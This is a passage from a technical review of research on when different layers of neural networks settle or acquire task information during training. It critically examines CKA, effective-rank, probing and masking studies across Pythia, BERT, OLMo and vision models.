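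They then built dictionaries every 10,000 steps for all but the last layer of Pythia 70M, 160M and 410M. Only the first two layers reached a similarity of 1 with the final checkpoint during the last third of training. Just before the end of training, similarity was lower for each successive layer.

This supports the input-first order, but here the first layers settle much later in training. The last third of a Pythia run begins around step 95,000, long after most linguistic properties have become readable. However, a similarity of 1 requires identical dictionaries, which is a far stricter criterion than a CKA of 0.45. Pythia's learning rate also falls toward the end of training, so every layer changes more slowly. That could explain why dictionaries stabilize so late, but not why only the first two layers' dictionaries became identical to their final versions.

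### Early layers that hardly change

There is good evidence that the first layer of a convolutional network starts close to its final state, so it doesn't need to change much to count as settled.

Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, trained image classifiers for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data), much longer than most published runs. They used CKA to compare each layer's representations between pairs of epochs. In ResNet-18, the first layer had high CKA across the whole run. With the Adam optimizer, it moved back toward its random initialization. Once the network fitted its training data perfectly, the first layer was more similar to that initialization than to its state at the epochs with the best test accuracy.

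The return to the starting point depends on the training setup. Sharon and Dar didn't find it in narrower versions of the network, or when they effectively switched off Adam's gradient rescaling. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler optimizer, the first layer also didn't return in this way, although its CKA stayed very high throughout. These results also show a weakness in the definition of settling, which depends on when training stops. If the run had ended at the best test accuracy, the first layer's final state would have been different.

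CKA may have missed some of what the first layer learned. As a second measure, Sharon and Dar trained a linear probe on each layer at many epochs and compared the probes' decisions. They sampled 2,500 points on each of 500 planes in the space of images, with each plane passing through three training images. The similarity of two epochs is the share of points that both probes assign to the same class. For the first layer of ResNet-18, this similarity varied more than CKA did, which suggests that the layer's information about the classes changed more than CKA indicates. The return toward initialization was also only temporary by this measure.

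Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, found little change in the first layers of other convolutional networks. They compared pairs of networks that had the same architecture but different starting weights. Their main measure of alignment is the correlation between two layers' activations after the rotation or reflection that best aligns them. Most of the final alignment between networks appeared within the first epoch, well before accuracy peaked, and the same was true when they compared each checkpoint with a fully trained network. But the earliest convolutional layers hardly changed, and their alignment sometimes fell during training. They explain that these layers are almost linear functions of the image even before training, which makes them easy to align.

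This study can't establish the order in which the remaining layers settle. The networks' weights were saved only once per epoch, so Kapoor and colleagues can't tell when within the first epoch the alignment appeared. They also warn that their measures may miss subtle changes that matter for the task, and Sharon and Dar's probes appear to have detected such changes.

The language-model studies don't rule out the same explanation for Pythia's early layers. Diehl Martinez and colleagues included step 0 among their checkpoints, so their data contain each layer's similarity between initialization and the end of training, but their criterion for early settling ignores this starting value. A layer whose similarity rose from 0.40 to 0.45 would pass, while one that rose from 0.05 to 0.44 would not. Leask and colleagues don't describe a comparison with the untrained model.

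### Vision transformers

The clearest exception to input-first order is the vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Sharon and Dar found that the representations in the 12 layers of ViT-B/16 shifted at about the same epochs, when the network began to memorize unusual training images and again when it fitted all of them. They attribute this to the strong effect of skip connections.

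Pythia's layers have skip connections too, yet its early layers settled first. Differences in what the researchers measured may explain part of this. Sharon and Dar compared the outputs of whole transformer blocks, which include everything that earlier layers added to the residual stream. If a few layers make large changes, all the layers above them will appear to change at the same time. Diehl Martinez and colleagues compared only the layers' updates to the stream, which makes differences between layers easier to see. The networks also differ in their data and task, so only a study that applies both measurements to the same model could test this explanation.

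Kapoor and colleagues found that, after the first epoch, alignment between independently trained vision transformers kept rising systematically only at the input embedding. Alignment measures convergence between networks, not whether a layer has settled, but this order is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if training simply finished at the input first and moved upward.

*IRIS* (Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that layers near the input keep developing after the initial phase of training. The researchers showed vision transformers striped patterns at 36 angles and counted the units that responded selectively to particular angles. They included only units whose selectivity was higher than shuffling the angles would produce by chance. Many units were selective early in training. The early-to-middle layers gained more of them over time, while deeper layers lost selectivity.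 The result doesn't show when layers learn to classify, because orientation is a general visual feature rather than a class label.

### Late layers inherit changes from below

Late layers could appear to settle last even if all layers' weights stopped changing at the same time, because a layer's activations also change when those of the layers below do. Suppose that the first layer of a small network has one activation. On three inputs, its values are $(1, 0, -1)$ at some checkpoint and $(2, -1, -1)$ at the end of training. The second layer multiplies them by 3 throughout, so its values change from $(3, 0, -3)$ to $(6, -3, -3)$. Both layers have a CKA of 0.75 with their final state, so the second looks as unsettled as the first, although its only weight already has its final value. In a real network, changes to a late layer's own weights add to the changes it inherits, which tends to make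 it appear to settle even later.

A late layer can avoid this if it compensates for the changes below, or if the similarity measure ignores them, as CKA ignores rotations. Compensation may also explain why the very top layers didn't fit the order in the CIFAR-10 networks. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, its output has to separate the classes in much the same way, whatever the layers below do. Results from Morcos and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained one group of five networks on CIFAR-10's true labels and another on randomly shuffled labels. Within each group, the outputs on the training images were nearly identical, even though the layers just below differed considerably.

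Raghu and colleagues, Morcos and colleagues, Diehl Martinez and colleagues and Leask and colleagues compare activations from whole checkpoints, so their estimates of when a layer settles reflect changes in earlier layers as well as in the layer itself. To isolate the layer's own changes, one could run its weights from an earlier checkpoint on the inputs it receives at the end of training, then compare the result with its final output. This test would be complicated by the fact that the earlier weights may be suited to inputs in different coordinates.

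There is some indirect evidence that the late layers' own weights do change for longer. Diehl Martinez and colleagues found that effective rank tended to keep falling in the later layers of small Pythia models. Effective rank depends only on a layer's own weight matrix, so changes in the activations inherited from earlier layers can't directly account for the fall. In the larger models, though, effective rank stabilized early in all layers. A stable rank also doesn't prove that the weights have stopped changing.

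### A settled layer may not be useful yet

Measures of settling don't use the labels, so a layer can count as settled even if its features carry little information about the classes. The shuffled-label experiment gives some evidence of this. Morcos and colleagues found that the early layers were as similar across networks trained on shuffled labels as across networks trained on true labels. They suggest that early feature detectors, such as edge detectors, are probably needed whatever the labels are. These features help the later layers, but learning them early doesn't mean that the early layers can already classify the images.

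A layer can also be useful long before it settles. In the convolutional and recurrent networks that Morcos and colleagues tested, performance had essentially reached its final level while many directions were still changing. A layer near the output in that state would count as settling late, even though the network was already using it to classify.

To compare input-first settling with output-first readability, researchers would need to measure both in the same training run. Raghu and colleagues already had a suitable tool, which they used to measure how strongly each layer's activations in an ImageNet residual network correlated with the logits of five classes. The correlation with "fire truck" rose at shallower layers than the correlations with four breeds of dog. This analysis compared layers only by depth. Repeating it at every checkpoint would show when in training each layer became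 related to the classes, which the settling plots can't show.

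## Does task information appear first near the output in small transformers?

The strongest claim that transformers learn from the output backward is based on Billa's small models, where effective rank collapsed most in the layers next to the output. In the smallest model, probe accuracy also improved most in the last layer. But Billa didn't report when each layer began to change, so these results don't show that the late layers learned first.

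### Eight tasks in one model

Each model learned eight tasks at once: copying, reversing and sorting lists of digits, comparing two numbers, finding the parity of a string of bits, addition, multiplication, and modular arithmetic (finding the remainder after a division). Every task has three levels of difficulty. For addition, the numbers have one, two or three digits. A prompt such as "ADD 23 45 =" names the task and gives the input, and the loss counts only the answer tokens. Each character is a separate token, so the answer "68" takes two predictions.

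Unlike probes for sentiment in a language model, the probes here predict the same tokens that the model trains on.

The six models range from 405,000 to 151 million parameters. Billa calls the four smallest nano (2 layers), micro (4), small (6) and medium (8), and the large model has 12 layers. Each run has a checkpoint every 100 steps up to step 10,000, and less often after that. A model counts as having acquired a skill once its accuracy is at least 50% at three checkpoints in a row. Models of every size learned to reverse a list within 700 steps. The micro model took 54,000 steps to learn the hardest multiplication problems, and the nano model never learned them.

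### What a fall in effective rank means

Billa measures effective rank with a formula called RankMe. Let $H$ be a matrix of one layer's activations on 200 examples of a task, with singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$. Then

$$\text{RankMe}(H) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

This is the calculation that Diehl Martinez and colleagues used on Pythia's weight matrices, applied here to activations.

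A layer's effective rank can fall without the layer losing information. If one of four equal singular values grows to 20 times the size of the others, RankMe falls from 4 to 1.7, but the other three directions are as large as before and a linear probe could still use them. Billa also doesn't describe subtracting the mean activation. Without that step, a component that all examples share counts as a separate direction, and effective rank falls as that component grows.

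The directions that dominate effective rank may also matter little for the task. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tested this on SciQ, a set of science questions with four answer choices each. Pythia-1B normally answers 84% of them correctly. When they kept only the ten directions with the most variance, accuracy fell to 23%, about chance. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 85%.

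### The last layer collapses most

In Billa's models, effective rank fell early in training, and at the lowest point it was smaller in each successive layer. These are the values for modular arithmetic:

| Model | Layers | RankMe, first layer | RankMe, last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Micro | 4 | 8.2 | 1.7 |
| Small | 6 | 10.4 | 2.2 |
| Medium | 8 | 14.8 | 2.3 |

In all 32 combinations of eight tasks and four network sizes, from micro to large, the last layer's effective rank was 30% to 84% below the first layer's. These aren't 32 independent tests, because they come from only four networks, each of which learned all eight tasks.

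For modular arithmetic, the last layer's effective rank fell to about 2 regardless of model size. Billa suggests that this is the minimum the task requires, since a network can represent remainders as positions on a circle, which needs two dimensions. Earlier research found such circles in networks that had already learned modular arithmetic, but Billa's models could not yet do the harder problems when their effective rank was lowest. At this stage, a model may instead have learned only which digits are common in answers, and so give nearly the same prediction for every input. Its last hidden state would then need few directions, and the collapse would be little evidence about the task itself.

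After a model acquired the skill, effective rank recovered in the middle layers but stayed low in the last one. Billa interprets the whole sequence as the output layer settling into a low-dimensional representation and the middle layers later reorganizing to support it. But a low rank in a trained network's last layer would be unsurprising anyway, because the last hidden state only has to distinguish the possible next tokens, while the middle layers also have to carry the numbers in the problem.

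### No layer has an onset date

Billa writes that the collapse "propagates top-down" through the layers, which implies that the last layer collapses first and the layers below it follow. But the measurements above compare layers at a single point in training, and the same differences could arise if the early layers started collapsing first. Suppose two layers each start with an effective rank of 20. The early layer falls to 15 by step 100 and stays there. The late layer doesn't change until step 200, then falls to 2 by step 500. At step 500 the late layer has collapsed much further, even though the early layer changed first.

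The percentages also compare the last layer with the first, not each layer with its own value before training. If random weights already give the later layers a lower effective rank, some of the difference existed before training.

The claim about propagation would need support from an onset for each layer, such as the checkpoint at which its effective rank has completed half of its total fall. Billa does not report these onsets. The closest evidence is a set of curves for the four layers of the micro model on addition, multiplication, sorting and modular arithmetic. In these curves, the deeper layers collapse more strongly and recover more slowly. The slower recovery may even be evidence against output-first order, because if a layer becomes useful when its effective rank recovers, the late layers become useful last.

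Billa has released the code and data, so other researchers could calculate onsets from the existing runs, but those runs might have too few checkpoints. The collapse happens in roughly the first 1,000 steps, and a checkpoint every 100 steps gives only about ten in that period. The learning rate also ramps up over the same 1,000 steps, which would affect when every layer starts to change.

### Hidden learning

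Effective rank doesn't use the labels, so Billa also trained probes to predict the correct output token from the hidden states. On all eight tasks, the probes could predict correct tokens at checkpoints where the model's own accuracy was still below the 50% criterion. Billa calls this "hidden learning".

The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the two scores measure different things, as Billa acknowledges. The model gets credit only if its whole answer is correct, while the probe gets credit for each correct token. A model that gets most tokens right can therefore have a low score. The table shows the nano model's scores at the last checkpoint before it acquired each skill, at medium difficulty. The last column estimates the token accuracy consistent with the model's score.

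| Task | Model, whole answers | Probe, single tokens | Model, single tokens (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy five digits | 0% | 81% | at most 35% |
| Compare two numbers | 49% | 94% | about 90% |
| Parity of six bits | 49% | 87% | about 86% |
| Add two-digit numbers | 43% | 75% | about 75% |

For copying and addition, the estimates assume that errors in different positions are independent. If each digit of a three-digit sum is correct 75% of the time, the whole sum is correct $0.75^3 \approx 42\%$ of the time. The probe's 75% would then be no better than the model's own token accuracy.

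The estimates for comparison and parity depend on how the models spell their answers. The answer to a comparison is almost always LESS or GREATER, written one letter at a time. A model that has learned only these two words will guess the first letter correctly half the time. If it is then given the correct first letter, it can fill in the rest. On average, it gets 10 of the 11 letters in the two words right (91%) without comparing any numbers. If Billa's probes count every letter equally, a score of 94% is only slightly better than that.

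The same predictable letters may partly explain why some probes score highly before training. Billa notes such scores for comparison and attributes them to the probe, which can learn to map the input embeddings to a few possible outputs even when the model's weights are random. Here too, only the gain since step 0 can be evidence that the model has learned.

Guessing also affects when models appear to acquire these two tasks. A model that has learned only the answer format gets about 50% right by guessing, and 50% is the threshold for counting a skill as acquired. This may be why some models seemed to acquire three-digit comparison by step 100.

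Copying is better evidence for hidden learning, because even a generous estimate of the nano model's token accuracy is far below the probe's 81%. Most of the models have a similar gap when reversing lists. But these gaps are between the hidden states and the model's output, so they don't show which layer learned first.

### Probes at two layers

The comparison of probes by depth comes only from the nano model, which has two layers. For addition, multiplication and sorting, probe accuracy improved 3 to 11 times as much during training in the second layer as in the first.

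This is the study's most direct evidence that task information becomes concentrated near the output. But it measures how much each layer improved, not when, so both layers could have started to improve at the same checkpoint. A late layer can gain more simply because more computation precedes it. Two layers are also too few to tell whether improvement moves gradually from one end of the network to the other.

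The collapse and the probe results are both strongest in the deeper layers, which Billa takes as confirmation that the collapse reflects learning about the task. But the two results come from different networks. The smallest model in the 32 comparisons of effective rank is the four-layer micro, while the probes by depth cover only nano. The reported range of 3 to 11 also doesn't include modular arithmetic, the task for which Billa gives the effective rank of individual layers. Running the probes on each layer of the medium or large model, at every checkpoint during the first few thousand steps, would test the connection properly.

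### Freezing a layer during the collapse

Freezing layers early in training could show whether the last layer's early changes matter. Billa froze one of the nano model's two layers for the first 1,000 steps and then let it train normally. In one run, freezing the last layer delayed three-digit addition from step 19,500 to step 33,500, while freezing the first layer brought it forward to step 11,500. This result would be expected if early learning near the output were especially important.

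The result did not replicate. With another random seed, freezing either layer delayed addition, and the six-layer small model showed no consistent difference between freezing one layer and freezing the other. Ordinary variation between runs is also large. In Billa's main results, the nano model acquired the same addition skill at step 7,500 without any freezing, 12,000 steps before the baseline in this experiment. With the last layer frozen, the model also eventually learned the hardest multiplication problems, which it failed to learn in the baseline run. This is the opposite of the expected effect. Billa concludes that the experiment provides no reliable causal evidence for the top-down pattern.

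### Does the collapse come before the skill?

Billa also argues that effective rank changes before performance does. At medium difficulty, effective rank collapsed to its lowest point before the model learned the task in all 54 cases, which covered addition, multiplication and modular arithmetic at six model sizes with three random seeds each.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the collapse happens near the start of training for every task and so will come before any skill that takes several thousand steps to acquire. It did not come before the skills that the larger models acquired within a few hundred steps.

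The lead also depends on how one defines acquisition. Billa tried an alternative definition, the point where the log-probability of the correct answer has made half of its total gain. By that definition, the collapse came first in 100% of cases for the nano model but only 22% for the large one. Billa prefers the accuracy criterion because models at that halfway point usually get fewer than 15% of answers right. Accuracy is a reasonable choice for dating when a skill becomes usable, but log-probability is arguably better for dating when learning starts, since it can rise well before the first correct answer.

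### Pythia's final layer

Billa repeated the effective-rank measurement on Pythia 160M, 410M and 2.8B, using seven sets of prompts that included subject-verb agreement, factual recall, arithmetic and ordinary text from the Pile. Effective rank fell by 50–90% from its value at step 0, reached its minimum between steps 32 and 256 on all seven sets, and then partly recovered. The order of the sets by effective rank was the same in the two smaller models and nearly the same in the largest.

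These measurements show that a similar early collapse occurs in models trained on ordinary text. They cover only the final layer, so they can't show whether the collapse was deeper or earlier there than in Pythia's other layers.

The lead over performance is harder to establish in Pythia. An earlier version of the paper, *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, found no consistent lead for individual tasks. Billa later screened seven more benchmarks for a skill that Pythia-2.8B learns late, and chose a logical deduction task that requires ordering several items. The model's accuracy was 0% up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training. Effective rank on these prompts was lowest at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000, about 49,000 steps before Billa says the skill emerged.

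The 410M model's effective rank on the same prompts also collapsed to a minimum at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000, but its accuracy peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%. The collapse and recovery therefore happened whether or not the model acquired a lasting skill, so they look more like a general feature of early training than preparation for logical deduction.

### Rank phases across depth

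Li and colleagues found a longer sequence in OLMo 2 and Pythia. They took the last token's hidden state at the last layer for 15,000 passages of web text. Effective rank went through three phases:

1. It collapsed quickly while the learning rate was ramping up.
2. It expanded two- to threefold. Over the same period, the Pythia models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data more closely.
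3. It contracted again, while accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose sharply.

The 7B OLMo 2 model showed signs of further expansion and contraction later in training. Li and colleagues describe the links to performance as mainly correlational.

The first phase matches the collapse that Billa found in Pythia, but the numbers from the two studies aren't comparable. Li and colleagues center the activations and apply the RankMe formula to the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values. Squaring gives the large directions more weight. For example, singular values of 3 and 1 give an effective rank of 1.75 by Billa's formula, but 1.38 after squaring.

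Li and colleagues also measured intermediate layers and found the same three phases throughout the network. They conclude that the whole network changes together in this respect, and that measuring the last layer is enough to track the change. This is consistent with Billa's finding that late layers collapse further, since layers can go through the same phases to different degrees. The result makes a large delay between layers less likely, but the measurements could have missed a short one. Pythia's effective rank reaches its minimum within the first few hundred steps, before the first OLMo 2 checkpoint after initialization, and Li and colleagues don't give separate onsets for each layer.

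They reproduced the phases in a much simpler model with one linear feature layer and a readout. Common classes separate first and the representation expands. Rare classes then have to share directions already in use, which lowers effective rank again. This drop occurred only when some classes were more common than others and the hidden state had fewer dimensions than there were classes. Otherwise, effective rank kept growing. Billa's models have a vocabulary of 41 tokens and at least 128 dimensions, so this mechanism can't explain why the last layer stays compressed after the models acquire a skill.

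The simple model also has a consequence for the order of learning. Let $F$ contain the features of each training example, one row per example, and let $W$ be the readout, with one column per class. Let $A$ contain the prediction errors, meaning the predicted probability of each class minus 1 for the correct class and minus 0 for the others. With learning rate $\eta$, gradient descent changes the features and the readout at the rates

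$$\dot F = -\eta A W^\top, \qquad \dot W = -\eta F^\top A.$$

It follows that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(F^\top F\big) = -\eta\big(W A^\top F + F^\top A W^\top\big) = \frac{d}{dt}\big(W W^\top\big).$$

The two matrices $F^\top F$ and $W W^\top$ describe how strongly the features and the readout use each direction of the hidden state. They always change by the same amount, so neither side can start to grow before the other. If the matrices start equal, they stay equal, and Li and colleagues assume an equal start to prove that features and readout keep the same singular values throughout training. The derivation relies on mutually orthogonal inputs and a single feature layer, so it leaves open whether an order could arise among the many layers of a transformer. It does show that cross-entropy loss doesn't by itself make the output side learn first.

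## What order do public language-model checkpoints show?

Public checkpoints let researchers look for output-first order in models that learn from ordinary text and have many more layers than the two where Billa compared probes. The clearest evidence would come from probing every layer at every checkpoint, finding that the late layers improve first, and using CKA to check when each layer settles. Some of the studies below use probes, and others use CKA or alter the activations, but none combines probes at each layer with CKA over the same training run.

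Two results from public checkpoints look output-first, but both are weaker evidence than they first appear. In BERT, an older language model, probes for sentiment rely almost entirely on the last layer at the start of training. When OLMo 3 learns to reason, layers 12 and 13 change before layers 8 to 11. The other studies point to the middle layers or to no consistent order by depth. Pythia's layers settled in input-first order when researchers compared them using CKA.

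### Sentiment probes in BERT

*Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) tracked nine linguistic tasks through the training of BERT, a 12-layer transformer that learns mainly by filling in hidden words. The tasks included sentiment and natural language inference, where the label indicates whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

The study used MultiBERTs, a public set of BERT models with different random seeds. The first checkpoint after the start of training is at step 20,000, when many of the probe scores had already levelled off. The researchers therefore retrained five of the models from their original starting weights and saved 29 more checkpoints of each, at step 10, then every 100 steps up to step 1,000, and less often after that.

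They didn't fit a separate probe to each layer. Each task has one probe, whose input is a weighted sum of all the layers,

$$h' = \sum_{i=0}^{12} \alpha_i h_i,$$

where $h_0$ is the word embedding. The probe learns the weights $\alpha_i$ together with its classifier, so a large $\alpha_i$ means that it relies on layer $i$. The PolyPythias probes combined layers in a similar way, but Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also report the weights, which show where each probe finds its information. They summarize the weights by their center of gravity, $\sum_i \alpha_i i$. This is 6 for a probe that uses only layer 6, but also for one that divides its weight equally between the embedding and layer 12.

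At the first checkpoints, the probes for sentiment and inference relied almost exclusively on the last layer. Their weights later spread over more layers. The initial reliance on the last layer probably came from the model's random starting weights rather than from training, so it is weak evidence for output-first order. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues explain that at step 0, a probe can either memorize word embeddings or use the random but consistent way in which later layers mix words together.

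Sentiment needs this mixing partly because the probe classifies each token separately, but every token has the label of the whole review. The embedding of "the" contains no information about whether the review is positive. Even random attention brings some information from the other words into that position, though, and each layer adds more. By the last layer, a probe may detect that "terrible" is somewhere in the review. Inference also depends on words elsewhere in the input. Grammatical relations, semantic tags and named entities depend more on the word itself, and their probes used both early and late layers at this stage.

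The next stage of training looks more like input-first order. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the center of gravity for all nine tasks fell into the lower half of the network. It then rose until about step 10,000, while probe scores were improving fastest. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that context becomes useful "from the bottom up".

The layer weights can't establish that order either, because they show which layers help most, not which began to help first. Suppose layers 4 and 12 both start to improve at step 200, but layer 4 is slightly more informative at step 500 and layer 12 is much more informative at step 5,000. The probe's weight would shift from layer 4 to layer 12, even though both started improving at the same step.

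The study has an untrained control only for the amount of information. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also measure codelength, the number of bits needed to describe the labels with the probe's help plus the number needed to describe the probe itself. They divide it by the codelength for the same model at step 0. This matters because even random models scored above 60% on parts of speech and coreference. But each codelength covers all the layers together, so the control doesn't correct the layer weights for the effect of random mixing.

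The tasks separated by depth much later, between about step 10,000 and step 500,000. Topic moved to lower layers, syntactic tasks settled near the middle, and sentiment and inference moved up to relatively high layers. The final position of sentiment and inference therefore wasn't simply left over from the first checkpoints.

### Reasoning training in OLMo 3

The other result that looks output-first comes from post-training, further training after pretraining that aims to make a model better at particular kinds of work. In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed OLMo 3 7B through supervised fine-tuning for reasoning, where the model learns to imitate example solutions.

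They use CKA differently from the settling studies, comparing the layers of one checkpoint with each other at 11 points within each layer. They then use the similarities to place the layers along a line, where layers that resemble the rest of the network in similar ways end up close together. A layer's displacement is the difference between its position at a given checkpoint and its position in the base model, before fine-tuning.

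Displacement appeared at layers 12 and 13 within the first 1,000 steps, at layer 14 by step 2,000, and at layers 8 to 11 only later. Within this group, the layers nearer the output changed first. But all seven are in the lower half of a 32-layer network. If OLMo 3 followed an output-first order, the change would have started in the 17 layers between this group and the readout.

The order within the group is also uncertain. Lee and colleagues show displacement at each checkpoint as a share of the largest displacement at that checkpoint, which can make small early changes hard to see. If layer 12 had moved by 0.10 and layer 9 by 0.02, layer 9 would look almost still, although it had begun to move. The pattern of displacement was 9% developed at step 1,000, 41% at step 2,000 and 97% at step 12,000, according to the researchers' index.

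A layer's displacement may not come from changes in its own weights, because its position depends on how similar the layer is to all the others. In six other sets of models, Lee and colleagues compared displacement with how much each layer's weights had changed. The median rank correlation was −0.014, so there was almost no relationship.

One experiment showed that layers 8 to 14 matter for reasoning. Copying these layers from the earliest stage of fine-tuning into the base model raised its accuracy on 87 math problems by 0.4 percentage points, and copying them from step 12,000 raised it by 11.5 points. But each test replaced all seven layers together, so we can't tell whether layers 12 and 13 became useful before layers 8 to 11.

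### Why post-training is a different case

Pretraining starts from random weights, so the question is which layers first acquire any information about the task. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 3's layers could already represent words and grammar, and the base model could solve some of the math problems. The first layer to change during fine-tuning may only be the one that needs the most revision, and it could have contained much of the relevant information for most of pretraining.

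The error signal also differs during fine-tuning. It reaches the early layers through a network that already makes sensible predictions instead of through random weights, so it is less likely to slow their learning.

*From Copying to Composition* (2026) gives some evidence that pretraining and fine-tuning can produce different orders. In the order it predicts for pretraining, one of its measures changes sign before accuracy rises. When the researchers fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B directly on the task, the model had passed the thresholds for both by the first evaluation, at step 250. One may still have come first within those 250 steps, but fine-tuning brought them too close together for the evaluations to show which. The comparison is between two measures of performance on one task, not two layers, so it supports the general caution about post-training but doesn't show how the order by depth would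 change.

Fine-tuning may still change late layers more than early ones. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) used CKA to compare four pretrained models with their fine-tuned versions, and found the largest changes in the later layers in every model and task. But this comparison measures each layer's total change, not when it happened, and the totals for late layers include changes carried forward from earlier layers.

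### Moral meaning in the middle layers of OLMo 2

Reblitz-Richardson's moral probes are closer to a direct test, because they cover each layer of OLMo 2 1B separately and include the untrained model. The results differ between pairs with a single morally loaded word and pairs that need context.

For the single words, probe accuracy was high at every layer from step 4,000 on. To look for an order before then, we can use the test of how much noise each probe tolerates. For each layer, Reblitz-Richardson finds the lowest noise level that brings accuracy below 60%. The lowest level tested is 0.1, which is also the score of a probe that is already below 60% without noise. The averages for the early, middle and late layers were:

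| Step | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 4,000 | 8.6 | 16.7 | 30.0 |

Before training, only probes on the early layers could tolerate more than the smallest amount of noise. By step 1,000, probes worked in all three parts of the network. After that, the late layers scored higher mostly because their activations were larger. If the layers learned to separate these words in a particular order, they must have done so before the first trained checkpoint.

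Probes of the untrained model do better at early layers here, whereas for sentiment in BERT they did best at the last layer. The choice of hidden states may explain the difference. Reblitz-Richardson averages over the sentence, so the probe has access to every word even at the first layer, while the BERT probes need attention to bring in the other words. An apparent order at initialization can therefore depend on which hidden states the researcher probes.

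The results by layer are clearer for the pairs that need context. Once probes could detect the moral meaning of these pairs, they were most accurate at layers 8 to 10, and this held through step 36,000. At the end of the full training run, accuracy was highest at layer 7, at 86%. Vocabulary can't account for this accuracy, because on the type of pair where words alone help least, a classifier given only the words scored 57%, while probes on the hidden states scored 85%.

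If learning had spread down from the output, these pairs should have become readable first in the last few layers. The middle-layer peak makes a simple version of that claim unlikely, but it doesn't show each layer's onset. Layer 15 could have passed 60% before layer 9 and still been less accurate at every later checkpoint. The published onset averages all the layers, so it can't rule this out.

The layers that are easiest to read may also not be the ones that affect the output most. Accuracy could peak in the middle layers only because later layers begin to replace general information about the sentence with information about the next token.

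### How much of each layer the output needs

Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, tested the effect on the output directly. They asked how much of a layer's activation can be discarded without changing the model's predictions. Their seven models include Pythia 70M, 160M and 410M, and they tested eight checkpoints and six layers of each model. The procedure at each layer and checkpoint has four steps:

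1. Break the activations down into many directions.
2. Learn a mask that gives each direction a weight between 0 and 1, with a penalty that favors small weights.
3. Put the masked activations back into the model and run the remaining layers.
4. Measure how much the predicted probabilities change, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they stay the same.

One kind of mask was trained to reproduce the layer's activations as closely as possible, and another to preserve only the model's predictions. The typical mask of the second kind kept 6.6% of the available capacity and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 73% and 0.4 points for the first kind.

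The masks that preserved the model's predictions copied the activations poorly, with a squared error of about 96% of the activations' variance. The predictions therefore depended very little on most of that variance. High-variance directions dominate CKA, so a layer could look unsettled by that measure because of changes that hardly affect the output.

In the Pythia models, the effect of masking, measured by KL divergence, typically grew during training across the sampled layers. At a fixed layer, the median rank correlation between checkpoint and KL divergence was between 0.83 and 1.00, where 1 means the effect increased at every successive checkpoint. The effect showed no steady trend toward the output, as the median correlation between depth and KL divergence at a fixed checkpoint was between −0.09 and 0.14. Because these are medians, an individual layer could have behaved differently.

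In OLMo-1B, the masking effect also grew during training, but it was usually larger in later layers, with correlations with depth of 0.37 to 0.63. EuroBERT-210M, which fills in hidden words as BERT does, had stronger correlations with depth, from 0.86 to 0.94, but its masking effect shrank during training. The models differ in data, design and size, so it is hard to say what caused these differences.

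For masks trained to reproduce activations, the effect also moved toward later layers across successive checkpoints in six of the seven models. If the masking effect measured learning, output-first learning would instead make the effect start in the late layers and spread toward the input.

But a larger masking effect doesn't necessarily mean a layer has learned more. A trained model has more useful information to lose than an untrained one, so the same kind of mask may do more damage. Bernas and colleagues also warn against treating these results as onset times. They didn't set a threshold for when a layer is good enough or find the first checkpoint at which each layer passes one.

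### Learning to classify from examples in the prompt

Language models can also classify with labels defined only by examples in the prompt. Suppose a prompt labels several complaints "bar" and several compliments "foo", then ends with a new complaint. The model should answer "bar", although nothing in its training connects that word with complaints. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced how trained models do this, then looked for the same abilities in checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B and 7B.

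The mechanism depends on attention heads, the units in each layer that copy information from one position to another. A head uses "keys" to choose positions and copies "values" from them. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the main steps are:

1. Heads in the early layers detect whether any label has appeared more than once.
2. About twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 write the class of each sentence into the hidden state of the label that follows it.
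3. Reader heads in the upper layers compare the new sentence's class with the stored classes and copy the matching labels.
4. Heads in the last six layers turn those labels into higher logits.

Gao and Gao tested these steps by changing one part of a prompt and moving the resulting activations into the original run. When they swapped the two labels throughout the prompt, the values at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 carried 86% of the effect on the answer. When they instead replaced a sentence with one from the other class, most of the effect came through the keys in the same layers. Replacing a sentence with another from the same class had almost no effect, which suggests that the class mattered rather than the particular words. The heads therefore use the class to find the right position and then copy the label stored there.

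Trained models also limit label copying in two ways. If no label has repeated, the reader heads attend to the beginning of the prompt and copy nothing useful. Gao and Gao call the signal that controls this a gate. About two dozen heads also lower the score of the most recent label, which prevents the model from just repeating it.

In the OLMo 2 checkpoints, copying labels appeared first, then withholding them, then retrieving a label by its class. The 1B model never learned the full task. Its size alone probably doesn't explain that failure, since a Qwen model with only 0.6 billion parameters has the same parts. Gao and Gao tested no untrained model, and their first checkpoint comes after 10,000 steps, so they could have missed earlier changes.

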